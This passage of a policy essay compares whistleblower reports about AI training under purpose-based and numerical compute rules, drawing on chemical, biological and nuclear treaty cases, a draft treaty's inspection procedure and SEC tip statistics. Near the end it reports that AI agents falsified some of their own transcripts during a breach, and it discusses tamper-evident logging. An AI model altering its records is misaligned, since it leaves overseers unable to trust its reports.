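| How to test that explanation | Ask experts to judge the project's purpose and autonomy | Find the other declaration, apply the official formula or ask for the exemption |

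The details of the second report must be consistent with each other. At full speed, an H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so run 14 would take at least 3 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 83,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need three and a half days and, at 700 watts per chip, about 58 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the company had only 100 chips and the employee said the run took a weekend, at least one detail in the report would be wrong.

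The company could not defend itself here by disputing how to count FLOP. Even if generating episodes took 89% of the total and the company left it out, it would still count 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it had to report in advance. A report about a run of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would be much weaker, because leaving out the same share would bring the run below the threshold.

With the first report, the investigator could confirm everything the employee saw and still not know whether the company had broken the law. The company might agree that its model takes 500 actions overnight but argue that the model is a tool for fixing bugs.

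The comparison is a little unfair to the first employee, who could have been more specific. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, asks whistleblowers for "specific, timely and credible" information, according to its *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. An employee can provide that under a vague rule too, for instance by naming the day the team raised the cap from 50 actions to 500, which an investigator could confirm in an hour. Specific facts therefore make a report easier to believe under either kind of rule, but under a numerical rule they may also be enough to establish a violation.

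### Salt mills and smallpox

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no numerical limits, requires no declarations of amounts, and has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, uses Biopreparat as its main example of a violation. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed this Soviet network in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, added his own account after defecting to the United States in 1992. They disclosed that the program had produced enormous quantities of pathogens, including anthrax and smallpox, and had prepared some of them for intercontinental missiles.

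American and British experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991, guided by Pasechnik's information. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the visitors saw chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. Their hosts said the chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

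Kelly considered these explanations false, so the visitors did believe Pasechnik. But they had difficulty proving him right to anyone who preferred the official account, because a machine that can grind dried bacteria can also grind salt. The Soviet government kept denying the program, and Russia acknowledged it only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

At Koltsovo, in Siberia, a technician told the visitors that the institute was working on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted him. Under an arrangement with the World Health Organization, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the virus, so its presence in Siberia would have been a breach whatever the purpose. That may be why the officials denied the work instead of calling it vaccine research.

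Limits on quantity would have been less useful than limits on location, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial. Similarly, training an AI model takes a measurable amount of computing, but afterwards anyone with the weights can copy it almost for free.

### Chemicals with declared amounts

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose and also sets numerical thresholds. It sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

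| Schedule | Example | A site must declare yearly amounts above | Routine inspections apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Declared sites |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne for most; 1 or 100 kilograms for a few very toxic ones | Sites above ten times the declaration threshold |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | Sites above 200 tonnes |

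A country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. If a worker reports that a plant made 40 tonnes of phosgene last year and declared none, inspectors can compare the declaration with sales and deliveries of raw materials, without having to find out whether anyone planned to use the phosgene as a weapon. If a worker reports a few grams of sarin meant for a murder, the amount is too small to matter for declarations, but the ban based on purpose still applies.

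Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Wasil and colleagues explain that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the accused country cannot refuse it. The treaty organization's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that countries tend not to use such inspections against a violator with a powerful ally. They propose that unusual patterns in computing should automatically trigger inspections of AI sites, so that no government has to make an accusation.

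Inspectors have used other procedures to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights. In 2024 the organization called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". Its laboratories later confirmed CS, a riot-control gas, in samples from Ukraine. Police may use CS, but it is banned as a method of warfare, so identifying the gas did not establish who had used it or why.

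### Uranium that Iran did not declare

Nuclear safeguards rely even more on declared amounts. Iran's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) required it to report any import of uranium pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran imported 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, 400 of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 of uranium dioxide in 1991 and reported none of it. The supplier country confirmed the transfers only after repeated inquiries. Iran acknowledged them in February 2003.

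Iran said it had thought no report was necessary because the total was less than one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to enriched uranium. Its arithmetic was correct. The 1.8 tonnes of compounds contained about 1,330 kilograms of uranium, and a kilogram of natural uranium counts as 0.0001 effective kilograms. The total was therefore 0.13 effective kilograms, the figure Iran gave the IAEA's board in June 2003. But the threshold of one effective kilogram determined only which imports a country had to announce in advance. Iran still had to report smaller imports when they arrived.

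The IAEA could therefore conclude that Iran had failed to meet its obligations without deciding why Iran wanted the uranium. Dawn's *IAEA not ready to take Iran to UN* noted that the agency avoided the word "violation" in its report, and diplomats thought it far too early to involve the Security Council. Governments still had to decide how to respond even when the facts were clear.

Inspectors also noticed that one small cylinder of hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves. By November, the agency had found that Iran had used the missing material to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (China Daily, 2003). Inspectors could detect the shortfall by weighing the cylinder, but they needed other evidence to reject Iran's explanation. The agency still had "no evidence" of a secret weapons program and said it would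 need time to conclude that Iran's intentions were peaceful.

Iran had tested the centrifuges at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility under the safeguards agreement, so Iran did not have to declare it and at first refused the agency's request to visit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, inspectors who returned in August found that someone had removed walls and repainted much of the site. Their samples still contained traces of uranium. A rule based on precise declarations can therefore leave inspectors with no right to enter places it doesn't cover.

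The import is the best of these examples of an accusation settled with a number, but settling it took nearly twelve years, and the confirmation came from the supplier rather than an employee. An AI company's nearest equivalent to the supplier might be the cloud provider that rents it chips.

These cases suggest that declared amounts make a violation easier to establish, but they don't show how much easier, because the treaties differ in much more than the form of their rules. Wasil and colleagues attribute the biological treaty's failure to detect the Soviet program to its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. The IAEA had inspectors, laboratories and a supplier that eventually cooperated, and might have exposed a good deal even under a vaguer rule. The Soviet Union was also a superpower and could resist outside pressure more easily than Iran could, and far more easily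 than a company can resist its own government. Neither case shows how an authority would treat a report from an ordinary employee. Pasechnik had directed an institute, so his word carried unusual weight.

### How a report would lead to an inspection

*Article X* of MIRI's draft treaty sets out how the new international agency would respond to a report about dangerous AI work:

1. An employee gives the information to the agency, anonymously if they wish, or to a member government.
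2. The agency's Information Consolidation division analyzes what it receives. Member governments can also request an inspection.
3. The Executive Council considers the evidence. It can ask for more, drop the matter or propose an inspection.
4. If a majority of the Council approves, the country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
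5. A team acceptable to both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection visits the site. It passes on to the Council only what is relevant to the treaty.

The agency could conduct at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, though a majority of the Council could change this limit. The article would also protect people who report in good faith, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids them to report.

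An inspection requires "credible information", which *Article X* does not define. Both employees' reports might qualify, but the one about run 14 would probably get more votes, since members could compare it with the company's declarations before voting. To judge the first report, they would have to decide what an agent is, and governments friendly to the company's home country could disagree about the definition, sincerely or not.

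MIRI's voting rule makes this more important than it is for chemical weapons. Suppose a report convinces only 15 members of a council of 41. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection would go ahead even if the other 26 voted to stop it, because stopping it takes 31 votes. Under MIRI's rule, the inspection would not happen, because starting it takes 21 votes.

The 24-hour deadline leaves little time to remove evidence from a physical site, and Iran left traces of uranium even though it had months to rebuild the workshop. But a company could delete a training log in seconds, and searching vehicles at the gate would not prevent that. Inspectors would then depend on backups, records outside the company or copies that the employee had kept.

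### Sorting thousands of tips

An authority that can carry out 20 inspections has to choose among the reports it receives, and there can be many. The SEC, which pays for information that leads to large penalties, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made 47 awards, as Beri and Baker note. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives about 27,000 tips and 48 awards for the following year. Awards rose to 65 in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) uses a broader count that includes tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, which reached a record 53,753 in fiscal 2025.

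The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024 and about 12,000 in fiscal 2025. Everyone else together sent fewer than 11,000 in 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025.

The SEC pays only if the information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, and a case can take years, so the small number of awards does not mean that nearly all the tips were false. But somebody has to sort the tips first. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the team has 30 to 50 employees, which would mean 540 to 900 tips per person in fiscal 2025.

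An AI authority would oversee fewer companies and might receive far fewer reports. If it received 1,000 a year, and each were a claim about agent training that took an expert two days to assess, the authority would need 2,000 working days, or about eight full-time experts. They would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

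If the reports were about undeclared runs, a clerk could check each one against the company's declarations in ten minutes and finish in about 170 hours. That would quickly rule out reports about runs the company had declared. But run 14 would be missing from the declarations whether the company had hidden it or the employee had invented it. To find out which, the authority would need the company's job records and someone able to read them, so it would still save time, but less than the ten-minute search suggests.

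The SEC's figures cannot show how large any advantage from naming an amount would be, because they group tips by subject, such as market manipulation or fraudulent offerings, and not by whether they include one.

### Invented, mistaken and altered numbers

An employee can also get a number wrong. "3e23" and "3e22" differ by one character, but under MIRI's limits the first would be an illegal amount of post-training and the second would only require an advance report. The employee might also read a planned budget as the amount used, or a total for several runs as the total for one. An investigator with the records can usually correct such mistakes easily, but by then the company may have had to hand over sensitive files.

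Deliberately false reports are a bigger problem, because precise details can make them more persuasive. *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (Bell and Loftus, 1989) found that mock jurors could be swayed by a witness's memory for trivial details, such as exactly which items a customer had bought in a shop. An official might likewise trust a report that mentions "run 14" and "3 × 10^23" over one that says "they are training an agent", although anyone who knows how the company names its runs could make up the first report, and the second might be true.

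In a well-known arms control case, American intelligence agencies received reports in 2001 and 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. The documents behind the reports were forged. The IAEA obtained copies in February 2003 and exposed them within weeks, partly because one letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade before its date. The precise claim had circulated among governments for more than a year, but its details also made it possible to disprove.

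Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If false reports often led to fines, companies would expect to pay whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. An authority that receives a precise number should therefore check the records before imposing any penalty.

Checking works only if the records are accurate. Suppose an authority receives 100 reports of undeclared runs, of which 60 are true. With accurate logs, it might confirm 57 of the true reports and mistakenly confirm 4 of the false ones, so 93% of the reports it confirmed would be true. Now suppose companies alter their logs so well that it can confirm only 20 of the true reports, while still confirming the same 4 false ones. Of the 76 unconfirmed reports, 40 would be true. An official who took a clean log as proof of innocence would be wrong about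 more than half of them, and might treat honest employees as liars.

A company could easily alter one log, but the cloud bill, the electricity records and the other teams' chip bookings would have to match it. Changing all of these would take more people, any of whom could become a witness. Agents could also falsify records without any person's involvement, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face breach. An investigator counting an agent's actions would do better to use logs that the agent could not edit.

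Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify each other's compliance with rules on data center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious work on special hardware and secure facilities. A national regulator has an easier task because it can demand documents and question staff under oath. It could also require companies to submit a hash of each day's logs, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. The regulator could then detect later edits, but not a number that was false when the company first recorded it.
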